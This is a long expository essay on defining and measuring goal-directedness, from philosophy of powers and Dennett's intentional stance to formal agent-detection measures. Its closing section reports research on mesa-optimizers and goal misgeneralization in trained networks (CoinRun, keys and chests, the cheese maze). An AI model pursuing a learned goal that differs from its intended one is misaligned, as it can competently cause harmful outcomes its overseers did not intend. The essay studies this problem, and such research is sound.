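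The shadows are a harder case, because the proposal does not settle which cases to count. The bird nearly always fails in its own surroundings, but it does well if we count every place where it could hunt. A high proportion is also a poor sign of a goal. A clumsy cat might catch a mouse in one case out of ten, while a marble released inside a bowl reaches the bottom in practically all cases. The same cat would reach a bowl of cream nearly every time, so by this measure cream would explain its crouching better than mice would. Calling a proportion "suitable" whenever it gives the right answer would make the analysis trivial again. Tugby considers the proposal one of the more promising, and notes that Barbara Vetter has raised a triviality objection to it.

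Tugby thinks that even if someone found a condition that worked, we would still have to ask what makes the counterfactuals true. If the dog would leave *because* it wants to get out, then the goal explains the counterfactual, not the other way round. A defender of the theory can answer that the dog's nervous system makes the counterfactuals true, just as a thermostat's wiring determines what it would do on a colder day. Tugby grants that such an answer may be possible. It explains the dog's movements well, but the nervous system makes many counterfactuals true, and the theory still has to say which of them amount to a goal.

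### Goals as powers

Some philosophers have concluded that dispositions can't be reduced to counterfactuals. They hold that things have real *powers*, and that each power is by its nature directed toward a certain result, its *manifestation*, even if that result never occurs. Salt that never gets wet still has the power to dissolve. On this view, counterfactuals are evidence of powers, and the powers make them true.

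Tugby extends the view to goals. A goal-directed system has a power to bring about a certain outcome, even if it never uses that power successfully. The cat's failure to catch a mouse is then no more puzzling than the salt's failure to dissolve. A missile that never leaves its storage bay can also be goal-directed on this view, since a power can be dormant.

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a power to be directed at something, and Tugby sets out three main options. George Molnar held that this directedness is *intentionality*, the feature by which a thought is about something. A person can think about unicorns although there are none, and similarly salt can be directed at dissolving even if it never dissolves. But Molnar's view implies that even electrons have intentional states. Tugby also objects that a thought about something need not tend to bring it about, whereas a power,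 once active, works toward its manifestation.

A second option makes directedness a relation between properties. A relation needs two things to relate, which is awkward if the salt never dissolves. Tugby answers that the power is related to dissolving as a general type, which exists as an abstract object even if nothing ever dissolves. The third option, which Kroll defended in 2017, treats a power as a state of being directed at an end and does not explain the directedness further. Critics object that this idea is no clearer than the idea of a disposition.

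None of these options settles whether the cat is after a mouse or cream. The cat presumably has the power to catch mice and the power to find cream. Tugby distinguishes active goals from dormant ones, so one could say that only the power to catch mice is active while the cat crouches. That is probably true, but the theory gives us no way to tell which power is active.

Impossible goals are also difficult for the view. Ehring imagined Smith, who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, although nobody has the power to do that. Tugby suggests that travelling faster than light could still exist as an abstract type, and that Smith's power is directed at this type. This does not obviously work for a mathematician who tries to prove a false conjecture, because success would be logically impossible. Tugby says that such cases may involve a separate kind of goal-directedness that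 belongs to intentional action. That would be a serious concession, since trying to prove something is one of the clearest examples of pursuing a goal.

### Is gravity directed at anything?

If every power is directed at its manifestation, then things other than goals are directed too. Scientists often define mass by what it enables a body to do, which is attract other bodies and resist acceleration. On the powers view, then, every boulder and every speck of dust is directed at attracting other bodies.

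Tugby accepts this and calls such powers *end-directed*. He reserves "goal-directed" for the powers of complex systems that behave persistently and plastically. A rolling marble knocked off course does not return to its old line, whereas a homing missile does. But a marble in a bowl comes back, and a collapsing gas cloud can still form stars after a large disturbance. The powers view thus relies on persistence and plasticity, as did the theories it was meant to replace, so it has the same equilibrium problem. Tugby is inclined to set the threshold for goal-directedness low, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright is willing to call all powers goal-directed.

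Gravity differs from the cat in a way that these thresholds miss. A stone on a shelf attracts the Earth whether or not its pull moves anything, and it will pull just as hard after a thousand years on the shelf. A cat will probably not keep crouching at a hole for a thousand evenings if no mouse ever comes out. The cat's behavior depends on what it leads to, or at least on what it has led to before.

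### If the effects had been different

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base a definition on this kind of dependence. In their definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

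Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. With probability p it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left the rest of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

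With p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, trying to go right gives the mouse a 0.7 chance of reaching the cheese, and trying to go left gives it 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if the ice gets slippery enough. With p at 0.25 and q back at 0.9, trying to go right has only a 0.3 chance of success, so the mouse should head left, away from where the cheese probably is, to slide into it. A mouse that learned to do this over repeated trials would be an agent by the definition, and its behaviour would resemble a detour.

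Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. If instead the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, it should stop adapting to the position of the cheese as well. If it adapted anyway, Kenton and colleagues would not count its movement as a decision, because the response would not depend on any consequences.

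The marble fails at this last step. When someone tilts the bowl, the marble rolls to a different place as if it had adapted, but the slope changes its motion directly, not by changing what the motion achieves. If an experimenter picked the marble up after every roll and put it down at random, its rolling would make no difference to where it ended up, yet it would still roll down whatever slope it was on. The same experiment excludes the iron balls above movable magnets, which retargetability could not exclude, without relying on value or evolutionary history.

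The thermostat fails too, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Suppose someone replaces the heater in the house described earlier with a unit that cools when it receives the same signal. If the dial is at 20 °C, the house at 19 °C and the air outside at 10 °C, the unit removes 6 kilowatts of heat while another 1.8 leak out through the walls. The house cools by nearly 3 degrees an hour. The thermostat has no way to reverse the connection, so it signals for more "heat" as the house gets colder, which makes the cooling faster.

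The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if heaters had worked this way. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They say the same of most AI systems that learn by trial and error. Training would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished system no longer adapts. This may tell us little about the thermostat itself. A plumber who blocked a pipe with a rock would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber also form an agent, but the plumber does all the adapting. A thermostat that checked whether its signals warmed the room, and reversed them if they did not, would be an agent on its own.

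The criterion may also be too strict. The faulty robot that takes pebbles around the end of a fence could be following a fixed program, and if someone crossed the wires to its wheels, it might drive backwards forever. It passes the detour test because its program already covers fences, but it is not an agent on this definition because the program never changes. Most people would still say it was trying to move the pebbles until someone crossed the wires.

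The criterion works better for the cat than the earlier counterfactuals. Suppose the mice switch from the hole in the hall to one in the kitchen. If the cat has several nights to discover this and then moves to the kitchen, where it crouches depends on where the mice come out. Suppose that on other nights the owner starts putting cream in the bedroom instead of the hall. If the cat learns this and still waits at the hole, it is not crouching there to get cream, however eagerly it would drink some. No mouse has to appear on the evening Scheffler described, because the cat's goal depends on how its crouching would have changed if mice had behaved differently.

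A cat that stayed in the hall would be harder to interpret. It might not be after mice, or it might not have noticed that they had moved. Kenton and colleagues require the experimenter to make each change in a way that the system can respond to, and they assume that agents always choose the best policy available, which rules out Nissen's person who gives up at the sight of the lock. If moving were the only evidence that the cat had noticed, no result could count against its having the goal, and the condition would be as trivial as the exclusion of obstacles. There is usually other evidence, such as whether the cat turns its ears toward the kitchen when something scratches there.

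The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model omits an agent's actual goal, their method will mistake something that leads to that goal for the goal itself. If the model included the cat's position but not the mice, the method could identify being near the hole as the cat's goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the method finds an agent in one description of a situation but not in another that is essentially the same, depending on whether the description has separate variables for how each thing responds to the others. It also criticizes the method for giving only a yes or no answer, and proposes a continuous measure. A cat that changes holes after two nights and one that takes a month both count as agents under the 2022 definition, though the first cat's waiting depends much more closely on where the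 mice are.

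## An object moving across a grid, seen only from outside

An observer watches an object move from square to square on a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The object might be heading for a balloon, or it might be following a simple rule, such as turning right at every wall. The observer can't look inside it and doesn't know who made it or why. Interpretive accounts of goal-directedness suit this situation because, on these accounts, whether the object is goal-directed depends on whether attributing a goal to it helps to predict its moves.

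### Stones, thermostats and chess computers

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its circuits. From the design stance, one assumes the program works as written and traces its instructions. From the intentional stance, one assumes the computer knows the position and wants to win, and works out the most rational move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance.

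The intentional stance also works for a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, although an engineer can predict this without the stance. It even works for the lectern that Dennett (1981) imagines in *True Believers*, which believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

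A falling stone differs from the lectern because the desire we would most naturally attribute to it predicts too little of its behavior. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out that saying a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the whole path. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, but stating its goal takes only a few words.

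Bennett sets a similar condition for animals in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and physiology may reveal nothing that these behaviours share with each other but not with the rest of what the animal does. Describing them all as food-seeking then adds something to the physiological account. A goal description doesn't add this for a thermostat, because a single mechanism already connects everything it does.

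These comparisons seem to depend on how clever the observer is, which was also a problem with Yudkowsky's test for optimizers. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the stock market by calculating the movements of particles, so they don't need to treat a stockbroker as wanting anything. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order with many different finger movements and the market would have reacted the same way. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

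The reply shows that the pattern is real, but marbles rolling in a bowl have the same kind of pattern. Someone who calculated each marble's path separately could miss that they all end at the bottom. This convergence is plasticity again, and we can describe it without beliefs or desires. We need a way to compare the best description that mentions a goal with the best one that does not.

### Agents against devices

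Orseau and colleagues make this comparison with Bayes' rule, which adjusts the probability of each hypothesis according to how strongly it predicted what happened. They call a system a *device* if it is described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* if it is described by a goal that its outputs serve. If M_g is the probability that the agent account gave to the observed moves, M_d is the probability that the device account gave to them, and the two accounts start out equally likely, then

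P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

On the grid, a device responds only to its last move and to what lies directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 possible contexts and about 280 trillion rules that assign one move to each. The device account also allows for rules that are partly random. It starts with no preference among them and learns from the moves. In a context where the object has moved n times, n₁ of them up, n₂ down, n₃ left and n₄ right, it gives those moves the probability

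3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!.

M_d is the product of these numbers over all the contexts that came up.

An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. It usually makes the best move toward that balloon, taking the walls into account, but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If only one move is best at each step, and the object makes the best move k times out of T, then averaging over all possible error rates gives

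(1/3)^(T−k) / ((T + 1) · C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. M_g is the average of this over the four goals.

Orseau and colleagues then steered an object along various paths. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent account made the path about 940 times as probable as the device account did. The path also favored the agent account when the object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because an object without that goal was unlikely to reach the balloon even by a clumsy route. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, its path favored the device account by hundreds of millions to one.

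The device account also won when the object turned at every wall. The four goals in the comparison didn't include avoiding walls, though one could say this object wanted to do that. In another test, the object moved at random, and the comparison gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. Assigning each direction a probability of one in four would have predicted those moves better than either account did, so the 92 per cent means only that the device account did less badly than the other.

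### Ten steps in a straight line

Much depends on the list of descriptions. For example, suppose an object already moving right across an open floor makes ten more moves to the right, toward a balloon 12 squares away. The other balloons lie in other directions, so none of these moves is the best move toward any of them.

For the balloon ahead, T and k are both 10, and the formula gives 1/11. This is one goal out of four and the others contribute almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/44. All ten moves happen in the same context, with an empty square ahead and a last move to the right, so

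M_d = 3! · 10! / 13! = 6/(11 · 12 · 13) = 1/286.

The probability that the object is an agent is then

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

A puck sliding over smooth ice would get the same result if a balloon happened to be in front of it, and the figure would be 0.998 after 100 squares. The device account does badly because it has to learn from scratch which of four moves the object makes in this context, while the agent account allows only four possible goals.

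Now add one more device, which simply repeats its last move, and give it half the weight of the device account. If it never makes mistakes, it gives the ten moves a probability of 1, so M_d rises to about 0.50 and the probability of an agent falls to 0.04. This is a little unfair, since the agents have to allow for mistakes. If the new device has the same unknown error rate as the agents, it gives the moves a probability of 1/11, and

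M_d = ½ · 1/11 + ½ · 1/286 ≈ 0.047.

The probability that the object is an agent is then about 0.33, and it never rises above one third, however far the object goes in a straight line. The object is still moving just as it was before. Anyone who had seen a puck would have put the new device on the list, but it can't be derived from the formulas.

The result depends just as much on which kinds of agents are on the list. In another experiment, the object headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The odds were about a trillion to one in favor of the device account if agents had to keep the same goal throughout. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds were about 700 trillion to one in favor of the agent account.

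Orseau and colleagues also consider replacing the hand-made list of devices with every rule that a computer could follow, giving shorter programs more weight. But some of these programs contain a goal and a method of planning, so any agent can also be described as a device with a limited increase in program length. Penalising slow programs as well creates the opposite problem. Devices are then penalised for the time they spend planning but agents are not, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this by counting each goal as twice its actual length. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide how large the correction should be.

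### Does a stone minimize anything?

Physicists can derive the path of a thrown stone from a principle that sounds like a goal. For a stone of mass m with height h and speed v, they subtract the potential energy from the kinetic energy at each moment and add up the results over the whole flight:

S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt.

S is the *action*. Among all conceivable paths between two given points in a given time, the stone follows one for which S is *stationary*, meaning a tiny change in the path makes practically no difference to S.

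Suppose someone throws a stone straight up and catches it after a time T. Consider paths of the form h = a·t(T − t), where a larger a means that the stone goes higher. For these paths,

S = (mT³/6)(a² − ga),

which is lowest when a = g/2. If T is 2 seconds, this path rises 4.9 metres, and that is what a real stone does. It is tempting to say that the stone is trying to keep its action low, and that this goal predicts the parabola that "wanting to reach the ground" left unexplained.

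However, the calculation assumes where the stone will be caught and when. If someone throws it harder, it ends up somewhere else at that time, and its path to the new place has stationary action too. The principle therefore gives the stone no particular outcome to pursue. It is also mathematically equivalent to Newton's law of motion for a stone, so the two descriptions give every path the same probability. By Bayes' rule, no observation of the stone can favour one description over the other.

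A path of stationary action isn't always the path of least action. If a frictionless pendulum makes small swings for longer than half a period, some nearby paths between the same endpoints have less action than the one it follows. The principle of stationary action, in its usual form, also covers only motion without friction, so it doesn't describe the convergence that makes people wonder whether a marble has a goal.

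### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, also starts from Dennett, but it compares a goal with pure chance and not with a list of devices. The measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Let π be the system's policy, and let U be a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score. Then

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | inputs) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

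The sum covers all the system's decisions D, and |D| is the number of options in each. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. Each π* is a hypothetical policy that earns some average score on U and is otherwise as random as possible, and the maximum selects the one that predicts the system best. The first logarithm measures how well that policy predicts each decision, and the second measures how well random guessing does.

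In the main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best imaginary policy also goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so with natural logarithms

MEG = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utility function predicts its behaviour equally well when its sign is reversed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

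One test of the measure used a small grid world where an object has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The score fell toward zero as more of the object's moves became random. It also fell when the target grew from one square to four, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the moves, the score stayed high. The object was always going to the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal described its behavior better than the one it had been optimized for.

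They also prove that a system is not goal-directed toward anything it cannot affect. If its decisions make no difference to the score, every policy has the same average score. The most random of these policies chooses actions uniformly at random, so the two logarithms cancel and MEG is zero. For example, a rooster that crows before every sunrise has zero MEG for making the sun rise.

This result doesn't exclude the marble. Suppose someone treats "roll left" and "roll right" as the marble's options and gives it a point for getting closer to the bottom of the bowl. Its rolling affects its position, and it always rolls toward the bottom, so it earns the full 0.69 for each move. MEG gives the marble a high score because it compares the goal's predictions with blind guessing, which predicts poorly. It doesn't compare them with predictions based on the slope of the bowl, which are just as accurate.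 To exclude the marble, someone has to decide beforehand that rolling is not a decision, for example by using a counterfactual criterion like Kenton and colleagues'.

### Arguments against an observer-free verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to that goal. In their view, one can establish each of these properties only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices that they describe as arbitrary.

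A stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 °C could have the goal of sending that signal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if we look at how its output varies, but not if we look at the fixed rule that connects input to output.

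These examples show that we have to choose a frame, but not that the choice is arbitrary. Speed is relative to a frame too, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet and leave a formal definition of frames to later work. Without that definition, we can't tell whether two observers who disagree about the object on the grid are describing the same fact in two ways or talking about different things.

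In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective and not of a system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems only react, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules through their activity, and only they can be agents.

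This still leaves the observer a choice, because the line between a memory and a rule depends on the description. The methyl groups on *E. coli*'s receptors could be described as a stored record that a fixed rule uses, or as a change in the rule by which the cell responds to food. Kagan and colleagues themselves put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, in Class II.

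*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) makes a mathematical argument about any system that receives inputs and produces outputs step by step. An observer interprets the system by imagining an environment that the system "believes" it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once.

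Every system has some permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, the observer can assume that success is impossible whatever the system does, which makes all behaviour equally good. A *deterministic* system, one that always does the same thing after the same history, also has an interpretation on which its behaviour is the only best one. The observer imagines an environment in which any other move would make success impossible. A random system can't have an interpretation of the second kind, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove these results in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*.

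An object that moves right ten times could therefore believe that a step in any other direction would burst the balloon for ever. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and say that the method of Orseau and colleagues would have to overcome it. That method does so by allowing only four goals and assuming that agents know where the walls are. The theorem shows that some restriction of this sort is necessary, but not that all restrictions are equally good, and McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot yet identify the better interpretations.

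The beliefs these interpretations attribute to a system can also be surprising. Suppose a system's first move succeeds nine times out of ten and takes it to room X, where pressing button A would bring a second success. Otherwise it ends up in room Y, where it needs to press button B to succeed. It can't tell the rooms apart. The system needs only one success, so its choice of button matters only if the first move failed, and it should always press B. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour could conclude that it was sure of being in Y, although it is usually in X.

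In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize MEG by replacing the cheese in the mouse example with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to reach the black hole then behaves the same as one that moves at random. They conclude that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model.

The example is less damaging than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If the score depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy earns the same score and MEG is exactly zero for every mouse. This makes sense, because the mouse reaches the black hole whatever it does, so its moves are no evidence that it is pursuing that outcome. If the score also rewards getting there quickly, the result changes, but MEG then measures pursuit of a different goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe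 a grid without any cheese, where they say all behaviour is equally goal-directed toward cheese. This is true only in the sense that all behaviour has zero MEG.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a better argument about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just something to stop its hunger, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. Each possibility calls for another experiment, and the possibilities are endless. The problem is harder with several animals, because each one's best move depends on what the others do, and the calculations grow exponentially. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

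### What a relative measure can show

The measure can still be informative even if one accepts that conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues similarly concede that any deterministic system gets the maximum MEG score if its "goal" is to perform the actions it performs, and that a system can score low because nobody measured what it was pursuing. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal pursuit that a chosen set of variables provides.

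The values 0.87 and 0.33 for the object on the grid don't contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions. Once someone has stated the goals, the devices and their weights, anyone can check the calculation. As in Dennett's account of the intentional stance, the observer can choose the descriptions but not how well they predict what happens next.

After the ten moves to the right, an experimenter puts up a wall that covers the square in front of the object, the two squares above that one and many squares below it. The object moves up three squares, right two and down three, and arrives at the balloon. Each of its 18 moves was the best one available, so M_g is 1/19 · 1/4, or 1/76. The account of a device that repeats its last move is wrong three times and gives the whole path a probability of about 1 in 420,000. The original device account gives it about 1 in 21 million.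 With half the weight on each device account, as before, the agent account is now ahead by more than 10,000 to one, even though the list still includes the device that had reversed the earlier result.

Someone could add a device that follows exactly this detour, but it would be tailored to what had already happened, like the lectern's desire to stay where it was. A different wall would require another device, while the description that mentions the balloon could stay the same.

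The result still depends on what the observer lets the devices detect. If the object were one of the 2010 oil droplets and the balloon gave off acid, the droplet could follow the same route once the acid had spread around the wall. An observer who knew nothing about the acid would conclude that the droplet was an agent. If the observer added to the list a device that moves toward the neighbouring square with the most acid, and gave it the same weight and error rate as the earlier device, the probability of an agent would fall back to about one third.

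The observer could test whether the object was heading for the balloon or the acid by moving the source of acid away from the balloon. If the object followed the acid into an empty corner, the balloon would no longer be a plausible goal. The observer still wouldn't know whether the object was pursuing the acid or just being pulled by it. To find out, the observer would have to change what the object's moves achieve or look inside it.

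## Neural networks trained to solve mazes and box-pushing puzzles

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations that depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly the network is doing. Let w stand for all the weights and L for the loss. If the steps are very small,

dw/dt = −∇L,

where ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and is longer where the rise is steeper. It follows that

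dL/dt = −|∇L|²,

so the loss can only fall. Apart from a constant, this is how the bead in syrup moves, with the energy V in place of the loss. Real training programs estimate the slope from small samples of data, so the loss sometimes rises for a moment, but on the whole the weights move downhill much as a marble rolls.

Engineers usually stop changing a network's weights when training ends. The network might then take in a picture of a maze and output a move, but the loss no longer affects it. Even if training pursues a low loss, the network it produces may pursue something else or nothing.

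Most of the networks discussed here learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a training program makes actions more likely if they have led to reward. Researchers call such a network an *agent*, meaning only that it acts.

### Bottle caps and learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training fits this definition because the training program calculates the loss. The weights move like a marble rolling in a bowl, but nothing in the bowl calculates the marble's height. An error in calculating the loss would send the weights to the wrong place, just as a candle under a thermostat leaves the house cold by making the thermostat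 register too high a temperature.

A *learned optimizer*, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Its objective can differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might still go to the doors, or it might skilfully navigate to the red objects. Seeking doors and seeking red objects would have earned the same reward in training.

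Some trained models are not learned optimizers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues say that the cap has been optimized for a purpose without having a goal. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan had earlier used this example, which he largely credits to Abram Demski, to argue against defining optimizers by their effects. Under such a definition, a system optimizes an outcome if the outcome is achieved much better than it would be if the system were missing or did something random, so the cap would count as an optimizer.

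One could answer that the cap is more simply described as a rigid object, so it need not be called an optimizer. Filan therefore adds the example of his liver, which is complicated and keeps him alive to earn money but is not optimizing his bank balance. A reader suggested calling such things "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan replied that natural selection would then seem to be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns.

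Definitions based on effects can also exclude real optimizers. Filan shows this in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, adapting a thought experiment philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. For example, suppose a second pebble-pushing robot stands ready to take over if the first is missing or broken. The pebbles reach the paving stone with or without the first robot, so under such a definition the first robot optimizes nothing, although it works just as before.

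Filan wanted a definition that could be applied to a program's code without running it, since one reason to find optimizers is to avoid running dangerous ones. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

The definition by Hubinger and colleagues is a step in that direction, but it may be too strict. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 2p items a day at price p, so that its revenue is p(100 − 2p). One program tries every price and keeps the best. Another differentiates the formula, solves 100 − 4p = 0 and prints 25. The second program represents the objective and will find the new best price if the formula changes, but it never compares two prices. If search means comparing candidates, the second program is not an optimizer under this definition, even though it has much more in common with the first than with a sign that always reads 25.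 Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose a delivery robot has learned to turn left at a certain corner, and the kitchen lies that way. If engineers block the corridor, the robot will bump into the barrier. Engineers who mistake its habit for the goal of reaching the kitchen will expect it to find another way, and they may spend months looking for an objective that isn't there.

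The opposite mistake is to take a goal for a habit. The engineers block the corridor and expect the robot to get stuck, but it reaches the kitchen by another route. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than a loss of skill. An agent that loses its skills in new conditions can cause accidents, but an agent that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Habits can also do harm, since a car that keeps driving straight ahead can kill someone without pursuing any goal.

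### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. In training, which covered 100,000 levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

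Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward, so training could favour one over the other only because it was easier to learn. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere even when the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth of the level.

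These results show that the original agent was not pursuing the coin. To find out what it was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was not simply heading for the wall. The training method uses two parts of the same network, an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it. Someone who looked inside this network for a represented objective could easily have found the critic's estimate and wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

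Moving right could be a goal or just a habit. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that chose at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall for ever with the coin behind it, like James's filings pressing against their card. They trained another agent with their own company's method, which used one bit of human advice about which of two rewards was correct. In the same level, that agent turned back for the coin.

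The small gap between 59 and 55 per cent confirms that the coin hardly influenced the original agent, but it doesn't measure how skilfully the agent reached the right-hand end. A better test of whether the agent was trying to get there would be a level where the only route starts with a long walk to the left. If the agent took that route, the habit of moving right could not explain it.

Langosco and colleagues formally define this kind of failure using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A network pursues the wrong goal if it earns little reward and the agent account predicts its path better than the device account. They tested the definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, not on the CoinRun agent. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. For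 an agent that runs right, the result would depend on whether the list of devices included one that keeps moving right, as it did for the object heading toward a balloon.

Their game with keys and chests is better evidence of a goal. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The positions of the keys varied between mazes, so no single direction of movement could have led to them. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. *E. coli* makes a similar mistake when it gathers around methyl-aspartate.

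None of this requires a learned optimizer. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate one, since a network could pursue the wrong outcome without any internal search.

### Cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has 3.5 million weights and receives an overhead view of each maze. In training, a piece of cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area of squares in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner.

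Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted the network's choice 82.4 per cent of the time. The researchers found that, for routes of the same length, the network was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was closer to the fork in a straight line. They conclude that the network has several goals, and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

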